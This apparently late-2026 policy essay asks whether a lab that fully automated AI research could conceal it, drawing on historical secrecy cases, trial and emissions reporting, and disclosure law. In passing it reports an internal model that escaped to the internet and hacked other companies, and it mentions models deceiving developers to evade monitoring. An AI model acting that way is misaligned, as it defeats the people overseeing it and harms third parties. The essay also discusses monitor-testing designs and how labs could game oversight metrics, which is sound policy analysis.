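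The Wrights thought it very unlikely that anyone else would build a practical aeroplane within five years. This was overconfident, though not absurd. Alberto Santos-Dumont made short public flights in Paris in late 1906, but nobody in Europe flew even a one-kilometre circuit until January 1908.

Early in 1908 the US Army and a French syndicate finally signed contracts with the Wrights, both requiring demonstrations. On 8 August Wilbur flew for less than two minutes in front of a crowd near Le Mans, and most of the remaining doubt disappeared. An AI lab that announced full automation but refused to show any evidence could face similar doubt. It could, however, have an outside evaluator vouch for it, as METR did for Anthropic's pace. The Wrights lacked that option because a skilled engineer who inspected their machine would have learned how to build one.

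### Google's tensor processing unit

In May 2016 Google announced that it had designed its own chip for running AI models, the tensor processing unit, and had been using it in its data centres for more than a year. It claimed the chip delivered roughly ten times the performance per watt of other hardware for this work.

By then Google had used the chips in some of its most popular products, including search. It had also used them to run AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, in the March 2016 win over the champion Lee Sedol. Viewers around the world could see that the program was very strong but could not tell what hardware it was running on.

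Google did not explain in detail why it waited. The obvious reason is competition, since its rivals also needed cheap ways to run AI and could have started designing their own chips. As far as is publicly known, no leak or discovery forced Google to disclose the chip. Google made the announcement at a developer conference, when it was trying to attract customers to its cloud computing business.

Google announced the TPU almost a year before it published a detailed technical paper on it in April 2017. Customers could not rent TPUs until early 2018, when Google offered a later version. The delay was about as long as the one before Google announced AlphaEvolve.

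### How the cases compare

The table treats the physicists' two attempts separately, because one failed and the other worked.

| Case | Length of secrecy | Who knew | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Under a month | Probably dozens of physicists | The French team refused to take part |
| Fission and the atomic bomb, 1940–45 | About five years | Dozens of physicists at first; later over 100,000 people worked on the bomb, most without knowing what it was | The United States used the bomb |
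| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | 25 days | Hundreds of thousands worked on the project; far fewer knew of the test | American air sampling |
| Public-key cryptography, 1973–97 | 24 years from Cocks's method | A small circle at GCHQ and its American counterpart, the NSA | GCHQ chose to publish |
| Wright brothers, 1905–08 | Nearly three years until a public demonstration | Anyone who believed them; at least a dozen or so witnesses | Contracts that required demonstrations |
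| Google's TPU, 2015–16 | Just over a year | Probably hundreds; more than 70 people signed the later paper | Google chose to announce it |

Secrecy lasted anywhere from weeks to decades, so an average would mean very little. The number of people who knew doesn't predict how long a secret lasted, although a simple calculation suggests it should. If each person has a 0.1% chance of revealing a secret in any month, ten people have about an 89% chance of keeping it for a year, and 300 people have about a 3% chance. Google kept its chip secret for a year even though hundreds of people probably knew, so either the risk per person was much lower than 0.1% a month or few outsiders were interested in chips.

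GCHQ kept its secret for 24 years. A secret with a 1% chance of coming out each month has only about a 6% chance of lasting that long, so GCHQ's monthly risk was probably lower. Few people knew the secret, and anyone who talked could have gone to prison.

### How well the analogy holds

The largest difference between most of these cases and an AI lab is that they had state backing. The Soviet and British governments could imprison people for talking. A lab can sue a former employee, but its researchers often move to competitors and take much of what they know with them. The physicists of 1940 kept their results secret without the state at first, but they had unusual advantages. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and by June the German army was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed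 the scheme six months earlier.

If government officials learned of the breakthrough early and wanted to protect it, they could classify parts of the work. The GCHQ case would then be a better guide than the Wrights or Google to how long the secrecy might last.

Only the Wrights had to convince a buyer. They hid their machine for nearly three years and then showed it, in both cases because they needed to sell it. Google paid for the TPU out of its own profits and was its own first customer, so it could announce the chip when it liked. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outside money, as the Wrights did, while Google DeepMind has a rich parent company. In 1939 the French physicists also worried that staying silent would lose them funding for nuclear power.

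Some breakthroughs become visible when someone uses them. An atomic bomb scatters radioactive dust, and an aeroplane can hardly fly far without being seen. Of the five cases, the TPU seems closest to automated research, because customers see a better model but cannot easily tell whether people, AI systems or new chips improved it. The TPU is also the only case in which the owner was free throughout to choose when to disclose the breakthrough.

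The comparison with the TPU has limits. A chip that makes computing cheaper is useful to its owner, but it does not design the next chip. Full automation of AI research could change how fast a lab's models improve, which outsiders may notice more easily than a lower electricity bill. Google's staff also had little reason to think the public needed to know about the TPU, whereas some people at AI companies already speak openly about the dangers of automating research.

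### Secrets that nobody exposed

Every case in the table ended in disclosure, since historians cannot write about secrets that nobody has revealed. This makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose 100 secrets began in 2000, and half come out after two years and half after forty. A historian in 2020 would know about only fifty of them, all of which had lasted two years, while the average for all 100 is 21 years.

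Public-key cryptography may provide an example of a secret that a table of known cases would miss. When Schneier wrote about GCHQ's announcement, nobody outside government knew whether the NSA had discovered it independently before hearing about it from the British. If it had, its secret had lasted even longer, and a table compiled then would have omitted it. Any table compiled before December 1997 would have omitted GCHQ's secret too.

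There is also a bias in the other direction, because historians write about dramatic secrets and rarely about companies that announce a result immediately or after two months. We therefore cannot use five famous cases to estimate how often people conceal breakthroughs, or to put a probability on what an AI lab would do.

### What a commercial lab could learn from them

Owners who could choose when to disclose a breakthrough tended to do so when they had something to gain. The Wrights demonstrated their aeroplane once they had contracts, and Google announced its chip when it was trying to win cloud customers. A lab that had automated its research might likewise time its announcement to coincide with a share sale or a large fundraising round.

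The lab could also expect to keep its method secret for longer than the fact that it had automated AI research. Physicists everywhere knew in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, yet withholding one measurement, Fermi's figure for carbon, seems to have held back the German effort for years. A lab could announce full automation without revealing anything as useful. But it might not always recognise which details matter, just as the Berkeley physicists did not when they published a step towards plutonium.

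Rivals can learn a secret before the public does. As far as the record shows, the public did not first learn the secret from an insider's leak in any of these cases, but spies were much more successful at passing secrets to rivals. By the summer of 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, weeks before most Americans knew that their country was building one. A lab that stays silent to protect its lead may therefore lose some of that lead while the public still knows nothing about the breakthrough.

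The periods of secrecy in the table are probably a poor guide to how much a lab could do before anyone found out, because full automation would speed up the lab that was hiding it. The Wrights kept building engines and new machines while they were not flying, but their secret did not help them work faster. A delay as long as Google's with the TPU could have hidden the entire rise in AI-led research at Anthropic between February and August 2026, along with whatever happened in the next six months.

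## What happened when other industries were made to report?

Drug companies, carmakers and self-driving car developers, unlike the Wright brothers and Google, have had to report things they might have preferred to keep quiet. Their record gives some idea of what a reporting rule for AI labs could achieve.

### Clinical trials

A company that pays for a clinical trial may be tempted to publish the result only if the treatment works. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had hidden unfavourable trials of the antidepressant Paxil in children and teenagers. Later that year editors of leading medical journals said they would not publish trials that sponsors had not registered at the start. Registration puts a trial on record before anyone knows its result, so outsiders can notice if the results never appear.

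In 2007 Congress went further and required sponsors of certain trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, this requirement does not apply to most of the more than 500,000 studies on the register, including phase 1 trials, which are usually a drug's first tests in people.

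For years it was unclear exactly which trials the law covered. The government didn't publish a rule to settle the question until late 2016, according to *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020). Results from the first trials under that rule were due in January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed the law.

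DeVito and colleagues then examined all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% in total. US government sponsors had the worst on-time rate, at 31.4%. The table compares these results with an earlier audit by Anderson and colleagues, which DeVito and colleagues cite, and two estimates from 2026. One estimate comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, and the other from an independent tracker, as cited in TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results*.

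| Audit | Reported within a year | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2015 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues, data from September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA, 2026 | Not given | 70.4% |
| Independent tracker, 2026 | Not given | 78.5% |

Reporting has probably improved, but by less than the last column suggests. The 2015 audit included some trials that the law did not cover, because, according to DeVito and colleagues, there was no clear rule at the time. Sponsors have also had longer to report old trials, so the share with results tends to rise even if sponsors don't report more promptly.

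The FDA can fine a clinical trial's sponsor up to $14,724 for each day that results are overdue, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of American academic centres. The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* calculates the largest possible fine by assuming that the FDA notifies the sponsor the day after the deadline and then allows 30 days' grace. On those assumptions, a sponsor that reported a year late could owe 335 × $14,724, or about $4.9 million.

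In practice, sponsors have not been fined. According to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021 by spring 2026. The FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists no fine against any of the eight recipients. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

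This leniency is partly the FDA's choice. The agency rejected a petition to impose fines, citing its discretion, but agreed to make its preliminary notices public, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, also blames the way Congress wrote the law, because officials have to search the files on each trial to decide whether the duty to report applies.

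On 30 March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers to report. Reminders from campaigners, who cannot fine anyone, seem to have had a small effect. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) found that compliance among 39 sponsors rose by an average of 2.17% during the months when the group pressed them to report, though it fell for some of them.

Many organizations ignore a reporting duty that nobody enforces, but the duty still has some effect. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors submitted many more results as the deadline approached, and that the median delay was 424 days, only 59 days over the limit. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, and the most experienced sponsors' odds were nearly twelve times those of the least experienced. A leading AI lab is a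 large company with plenty of lawyers, so it would probably file a report if the law clearly required it.

In the same data, however, overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them. One explanation is that universities miss deadlines through neglect while companies more often have something to hide. TranspariMED also thinks deliberate concealment is less of a problem in universities.

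An AI regulator would have to watch perhaps a dozen companies, compared with the FDA's thousands of sponsors, so it could read every report and question whoever wrote it. But it would have no register to check the reports against. The FDA could link its reminders to more than 3,000 trials because sponsors had already registered them. Nobody registers a line of AI research before starting it, so if a lab automated one and left it out of its report, the regulator would see no gap in the report. Requiring reports at fixed dates would expose a lab that filed nothing, but not one that filed an incomplete report.

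The FDA's deadline and fines would also work poorly for AI. Automation can advance so quickly, as it did at Anthropic in 2026, that a report due after a year would be badly out of date. A fine of $14,724 a day is about $5.4 million a year, or roughly 0.004% of Anthropic's reported cash.

A regulator may do better if it controls something the company wants. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, describes research on the follow-up studies that the FDA attaches to drug approvals. Sponsors had completed them for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results. A company that wants its next drug approved has good reason to satisfy the FDA, which may explain some of the difference.

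### Disengagements in California

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report every year how far the cars had driven and how often they had "disengaged". A disengagement happens when the safety driver takes control "due to a technology failure or other concern", according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).

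Miles driven per disengagement is a poor basis for ranking the companies. The DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The phrase "other concern" leaves room for companies to count differently, since a driver may take over because the software has failed, because a cyclist is wobbling, or because the shift is over. In its report for 2015, Google left out takeovers that it considered routine, and it used a simulator to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not stepped in. A company that counted every takeover would have looked worse as a result.

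Suppose two companies each drive self-driving cars 10,000 miles, and each company's drivers take over 20 times, five times because of a fault and 15 times as a precaution. If one company reports all 20 takeovers and the other reports only the faults, the first will show one disengagement every 500 miles and the second one every 2,000. The second company's cars will look four times better even though both companies' cars performed the same.

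Even the California DMV has not described the measure consistently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains its new rules, treats the old measure as covering any deactivation of the self-driving mode, including routine ones.

Companies also did not have to report simulations, tests on private roads or driving in other states. Nor did they have to report disengagements for services running under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can offer its cars to the public. The figures therefore covered less of a company's driving as its technology matured. And since precautionary takeovers could make a company look bad, companies had a reason to discourage them, even though regulators should want drivers to take such precautions during testing.

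On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted its most significant changes since it first permitted driverless testing in 2018, according to a California State Assembly (2026) briefing. It dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. The industry had asked for this narrower measure, arguing that the old one caused burdensome overreporting. The new measure is clearer, but companies still have to judge whether a malfunction caused the takeover.

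Other parts of the plan leave less to judgement. The measures the DMV proposed in February included hard braking, defined as deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A sensor can record that without anyone deciding whether it was serious. The department can now also restrict a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Such restrictions would hurt a company more than a small fine. The rules are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

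California's experience suggests that companies will count in their own favour when the definition leaves room to. This is a greater concern with AI labs, because the measures they publish are at least as loose. OpenAI has reported how often its agents needed human intervention, which is close to a disengagement rate. A lab could lower that rate by improving its agents or by telling staff to stop checking them. The step from AL4 to AL5 on Epoch AI's scale has the same weakness.

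A regulator also could not assume that a lab would skew its figures in one known direction. A car company always wants to report fewer disengagements, but investors and officials give a lab reasons to skew its figures in opposite directions.

A measure like hard braking would help, if someone could design one. A regulator could ask what share of a lab's computing power went to experiments that no person had approved in advance, and the lab's systems could record this automatically. Approval, though, may mean an hour of careful review at one lab and a reflexive click at another, while braking means the same thing in every car. Precise definitions would make labs' figures easier to compare, but the figures still wouldn't show how much control people had kept.

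### Volkswagen's diesels

Volkswagen's diesel cars met a precise limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, in official laboratory tests, but the results were badly misleading. Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* describes how the cars' software recognised when a test was under way and cut the harmful exhaust. It could do this because laboratory tests, unlike ordinary driving, follow a set routine.

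The people who exposed the software found it by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could run cleanly, according to a presentation by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of West Virginia University's test team. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) show that the university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

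Between March and May 2013 the team fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and on hilly country roads. They drove one car almost 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways between California and Washington State. The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that both were Volkswagens. The same two cars passed the standard test at a California government laboratory.

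The important finding was the contrast between the road and laboratory results, because a high road reading alone did not prove cheating. The third car, from another maker, was generally within the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on the hilly routes.

Regulators still had to find out why the Volkswagens behaved so differently. The team submitted its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. Its engineers admitted to the software on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report, and only after American regulators had made clear they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation.

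By then Volkswagen had been selling the cars in the United States for about six years. The ICCT puts the number there at half a million, and Transport & Environment puts the worldwide recall at 11 million. Neither the manufacturers' required tests of cars already in use nor the government's spot checks had indicated a problem. The Environmental Protection Agency tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. A university team with three cars and a small grant succeeded because it measured them in conditions the software did not recognise as a test.

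Independent measurement can thus catch what a company's own reports hide, but the automation of AI research would be much harder for outsiders to measure. The West Virginia team could test a car on the road without Volkswagen's permission. Testing a released AI model would not reveal whether people or AI designed it. The research happens on the lab's private computers, so outsiders need the lab's permission to see it, as METR did at Anthropic.

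A lab could also prepare for an inspection more easily than Volkswagen, which had to write software that could recognise a test. A lab that knew which project an evaluator would examine, and when, could have its staff supervise the agents more closely that week. Evaluators would therefore do better to choose the projects themselves, at short notice, and to compare the lab's reported figures with records kept for other purposes, such as logs of who started each experiment. The US Environmental Protection Agency drew a similar conclusion about cars in September 2015, when it told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for software like Volkswagen's.

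## Would the law oblige a lab to disclose?

Suppose an American lab fully automates its research in March 2027, releases no new model and says nothing about it. The lab already sells an older model in the United States and Europe, earns more than $500 million a year, and trains models large enough to fall under the new state laws on AI safety. Under the rules in place in early December 2026, plus a New York law that takes effect on 1 January, it would have to send officials a few confidential documents about risk, but none of those rules clearly requires it to say that AI now does its research. It might have to tell investors, depending on whether it was selling shares and what it had told them before.

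| Rule | What the lab would owe | Who receives it | When | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| California's SB 53 | Any material change to its published safety framework | Everyone | Within 30 days of the change | Yes |
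| New York's RAISE Act | A similar summary of risk from internal use | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | An updated report on the model it sells, if that model does the research | The EU's AI Office | Usually within six months | Not in full |
| US securities law, private lab | Nothing, unless silence makes its other statements misleading or it trades in its own shares | Investors | When it speaks or trades | Not necessarily |
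| US securities law, lab going public | Important facts about its business, risks and prospects | Investors | Before it sells the shares | Yes |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its most visible requirement is that developers publish a report on each new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, by the time they deploy it. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. The lab in the example has released nothing new, so it does not have to publish this report, however capable its internal models are.

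The lab does have to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

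Full automation could make such an incident more likely, but the law does not treat automation as a risk in itself. A lab that judged the danger to be low could describe its safeguards without mentioning that people no longer chose the experiments. A conscientious lab would disclose this, because the risk depends partly on whether anyone is overseeing the models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 does not specify what information about internal use developers should provide.

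The summary could also come late. If the lab automated its research the day after filing one, the next wouldn't be due for three months, and its models might improve far more in that time than they would have before automation.

Few people would read the summary even then. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public-records law does not cover them. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass safety-incident reports and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. That provision does not list the internal-use summaries, so an official who learned from one that a lab had automated its research might be unsure whether they could warn the federal government.

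The public is more likely to learn something from the lab's safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. The framework must explain how the company manages risk from internal use and how it reviews that risk before using a model extensively in-house. Suppose it promises that a named executive will approve every large training run. The lab could not hand that decision to AI without either breaking the promise, which would violate SB 53, or amending the framework and publishing the change with a justification within 30 days. A lab that had never promised human approval would have nothing to amend, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

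SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban would apply to a lab that told officials its staff still supervised its research when they had stopped, but not to a lab that said nothing.

Automation also would not count as a critical safety incident, which a developer must report within 15 days. Most of the listed incidents involve death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify if this materially increases catastrophic risk. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, finds that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have made OpenAI disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other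 companies' systems. A lab that automated its research without such an incident would have even less to report.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.001% of Anthropic's reported cash, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. A large lab would probably comply anyway to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit, but the fine alone would not deter a lab that expected secrecy to be worth billions.

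New York's RAISE Act would add little. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law more closely and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must send their internal-use summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, but the public can't request those reports under the state's public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million, and a similar law in Illinois also starts in 2027.

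A second or third state office could still be useful if the offices compared what a lab had told each of them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could securely exchange confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use.

SB 53's supporters see it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of the law published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules. The study lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address.

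### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most advanced models. Charnock and colleagues quote a passage requiring the report to describe how the company uses the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This comes closer than anything in SB 53 to making a lab disclose that it has automated its research, because a lab whose model does all its research is using it to develop other models.

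These reports, however, concern models on the market. If the lab had automated its research with a model it sells, it would have to describe this when it next updated that model's report. The Code requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable model on the market, with some exceptions. But a lab would more likely use its newest, unreleased model, and could argue that it owed no report on that one.

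An explanatory passage in the AI Act supports the lab's argument. It exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The AI Office could reply that research which produces the next product is essential to providing it. A lab would still have a respectable legal case for staying silent, at least until it put the next model on sale.

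### What the lab would owe investors

American securities law does not require a company to disclose every important fact immediately. In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled into a huge ore deposit in Ontario and kept the find secret for five months while it bought the surrounding land. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a federal appeals court accepted that the company had a good business reason to delay the news, but held that insiders who knew about the find could not buy shares in the meantime. An AI lab could similarly argue that protecting its lead is a good business reason to delay disclosure.

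A company doesn't have to disclose a fact just because it is material, but the law restricts what the company may say while keeping it secret. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in light of everything else they know. For uncertain events, courts weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. Full automation would almost certainly be material at a lab whose value rests on its research. Even a 10% chance that it would double the value of a $900 billion company would be worth $90 billion to shareholders.

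In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks. Shareholders who sold before the merger became public sued over the higher price they had missed. The Supreme Court confirmed that companies may not mislead investors about such talks, but noted that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. It treated "no comment" as silence. The case is a useful parallel because the hidden news was good, as full automation might be for a lab's shareholders, and hiding it hurt those who sold too early.

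In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over a half-truth, which is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, but not over pure silence. Suppose AI led 40% of the lab's research in February. If the lab repeated that figure to investors in April without adding that AI now did everything, that would be a half-truth. If it had never published a figure, it could stay silent. Courts disagree about whether a company must correct a statement that was true when made but is now out of date, so a lab that regularly publishes figures takes a legal risk that a silent one avoids.

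The federal appeals court that covers California has held, in cases against Alphabet and Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. A lab that warned that its models "may one day" run its research without people would be in a similar position if they were already doing so.

These anti-fraud rules also apply to private companies. But a private lab files no regular public reports, and when it raises money from large investors, the law generally doesn't require it to give them specific information. Investors negotiate for the information they want, often agreeing to keep it confidential. A few funds could therefore learn about the automation without the public knowing.

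Trading in its own shares would be riskier for the lab. If it bought shares back from employees in April while hiding the news, those who sold too cheaply could argue that it should have told them or waited. The lab could avoid this problem by postponing the purchase, but employees expecting to sell might wonder why it had done so.

A lab that was going public would find it much harder to stay silent. The document it files before selling shares must describe its business, its main risks and any known trends likely to affect its results. If the document omits a material fact that the rules require, investors who buy the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A lab that automated its research in March and planned to sell shares in April would probably have to amend its filing, as Anthropic did in November 2026 to update investors on its threshold for AI-driven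 progress. The lab would have to disclose that it had automated its research but could usually keep the method secret.

Once it had listed, the lab would have to file regular reports, as well as notices within four business days of certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, but a research breakthrough is not one of those events. Stock exchanges expect companies to release important news promptly, but they allow some delays, and investors generally cannot sue to enforce the exchanges' rules. Securities law could therefore force the lab to disclose around the time of a share sale but leave periods before and after it when the lab could stay silent. The law also protects investors rather than the public, so a danger to other people counts only if it affects the company's value.

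### Proposals that would reach the lab

Several proposals would narrow these gaps. The bills in Congress that Fist and colleagues describe differ mainly in whether labs would be asked about risk or about automation.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would largely extend the state approach nationwide. Developers would send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and explain publicly how they review risk assessments before using a model internally. The lab could comply without mentioning that it had automated its research, for the same reason as in California.

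The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, comes closer. It would require a report on an internal model that "when unprompted" has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. A lab could argue that its model was prompted, because even a fully automated research programme might begin with an instruction that someone wrote months before. Some labs' models probably met the "materially accelerate" test in 2026, so a lab might file its report well before March. That early warning would still be valuable, but officials might hear nothing more when the research became fully automated.

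According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state require companies to report something similar to the automation levels that Anthropic has published voluntarily. Under such a rule, a lab that had fully automated its research would have to report level AL5, unless it claimed that people were still meaningfully involved.

The same recommendations would let the state order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, as the governor's office explained in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials could then act on what they learned, but the lab would have more reason to hide its progress, because an honest report could lead the state to limit its work.

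The recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). But a California law passed in the regular 2027 session would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect immediately. A January 2028 start would be nine months too late for the lab in the example.

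Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a reporting standard quickly. Besides automation levels for each type of task, companies would report:

- how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without anyone's approval;
- which decisions, such as starting a large training run, the company reserves for people;
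- how often people reject flawed proposals that the company has planted to test them;
- any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people;
- how many deliberately planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers;
- how long staff take to review and fix problems that the monitors flag.

The planted proposals test human control better than a list of who signs what, because a manager who approves everything would do badly on them. American airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to see whether they notice.

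Officials would learn more from tests with planted flaws if they asked for the human reviewers' catch rate separately. Suppose a lab plants 1,000 flaws, its AI monitors catch 900, and its human reviewers catch 20 of the remaining 100. The combined miss rate is 8%. If the lab removed the reviewers, the combined miss rate would rise only to 10%, which might look like ordinary variation, but the reviewers' catch rate would fall from 20% to zero.

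Review times could show that people were losing control before they had formally given it up. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged records of agents' work each week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, the staff would need years to clear 5,000 flags from an incident, though a company could presumably assign more people in an emergency.

Fist and colleagues would like companies to publish many of the same facts, such as how much computing power they use for experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. But they would keep this voluntary and limit legally required public disclosure to risk management and related matters. This fits their general preference for policies that impose little burden if full automation never comes and do not create regulators whose powers someone could misuse. However, a voluntary norm would not make a lab disclose if it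 had already decided to stay silent.

The government can also seek information without a new law. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to collect information privately from AI developers. Fist and colleagues note that in September 2024 the government proposed a rule to make this reporting permanent, but never completed it. Congressional committees can also subpoena documents and executives to gather facts for possible legislation, and can hear the evidence in private. Both powers depend on someone in government thinking to ask. In March nobody outside the lab would have a particular reason to ask, and companies often negotiate for months about what they will hand over.

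### Objections to compulsory reporting

Companies worry most about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of how a lab uses its models could reveal where automation works best, and that a shift in computing power could alert rivals to a new training run long before the model's release. They propose that labs publish only broad summaries, or publish details after a delay, and give regulators and trusted outsiders the rest in confidence. SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, provided they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

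Fist and colleagues add that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general technical facts about how AI improves. They think the public interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs the commercial harm of disclosing it, though they would make exceptions for some new breakthroughs. Their argument is persuasive for partial automation, which every lab is pursuing openly, but less so for the first full automation, because rivals would not yet know it was possible.

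In that case, a confidential report to government is the better answer, since it need not reach competitors. The report could still leak or be stolen, and every additional office that receives a copy adds to that risk. This is a drawback of having California, New York, Illinois, Washington and Brussels all collect reports. Officials could reduce the risk by asking labs how much of their research is automated, but not which techniques they use.

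Because difficult benchmarks are expensive to run well, Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Reporting automation levels should take modest work for Anthropic, which has already calculated them, and more for a developer that has never measured them. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, which exempts small ones. California can also let developers report safety incidents under an equivalent federal rule, if one exists, so that they don't have to report twice.

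Another objection is that an honest report may bring regulation or bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot remove this risk, because the report may alarm the regulator. They reply that companies benefit from finding dangerous practices early. That may persuade a lab that is worried about an accident, but not one that has weighed the danger and wants to continue without interference. The objection therefore supports making reports compulsory, because the labs with the most alarming facts have the least reason to volunteer them.

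### What the lab could still keep quiet

If lawmakers had adopted all these measures before March, regulators would receive regular figures on automation, but the lab would have some control over what they showed. It could keep one employee to approve the agents' plans each morning and report AL4 instead of AL5. The planted proposals might expose this if someone other than the lab designed them and the employee didn't know which ones were planted.

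Pistillo and colleagues therefore want independent or government assessors to check the reports. They note that even in METR's assessment of Anthropic, the most extensive so far, the company and the evaluators changed the scope midway, which removed a planned check on how much computing power went to safety. A government could require the access that evaluators have to negotiate under a voluntary agreement.

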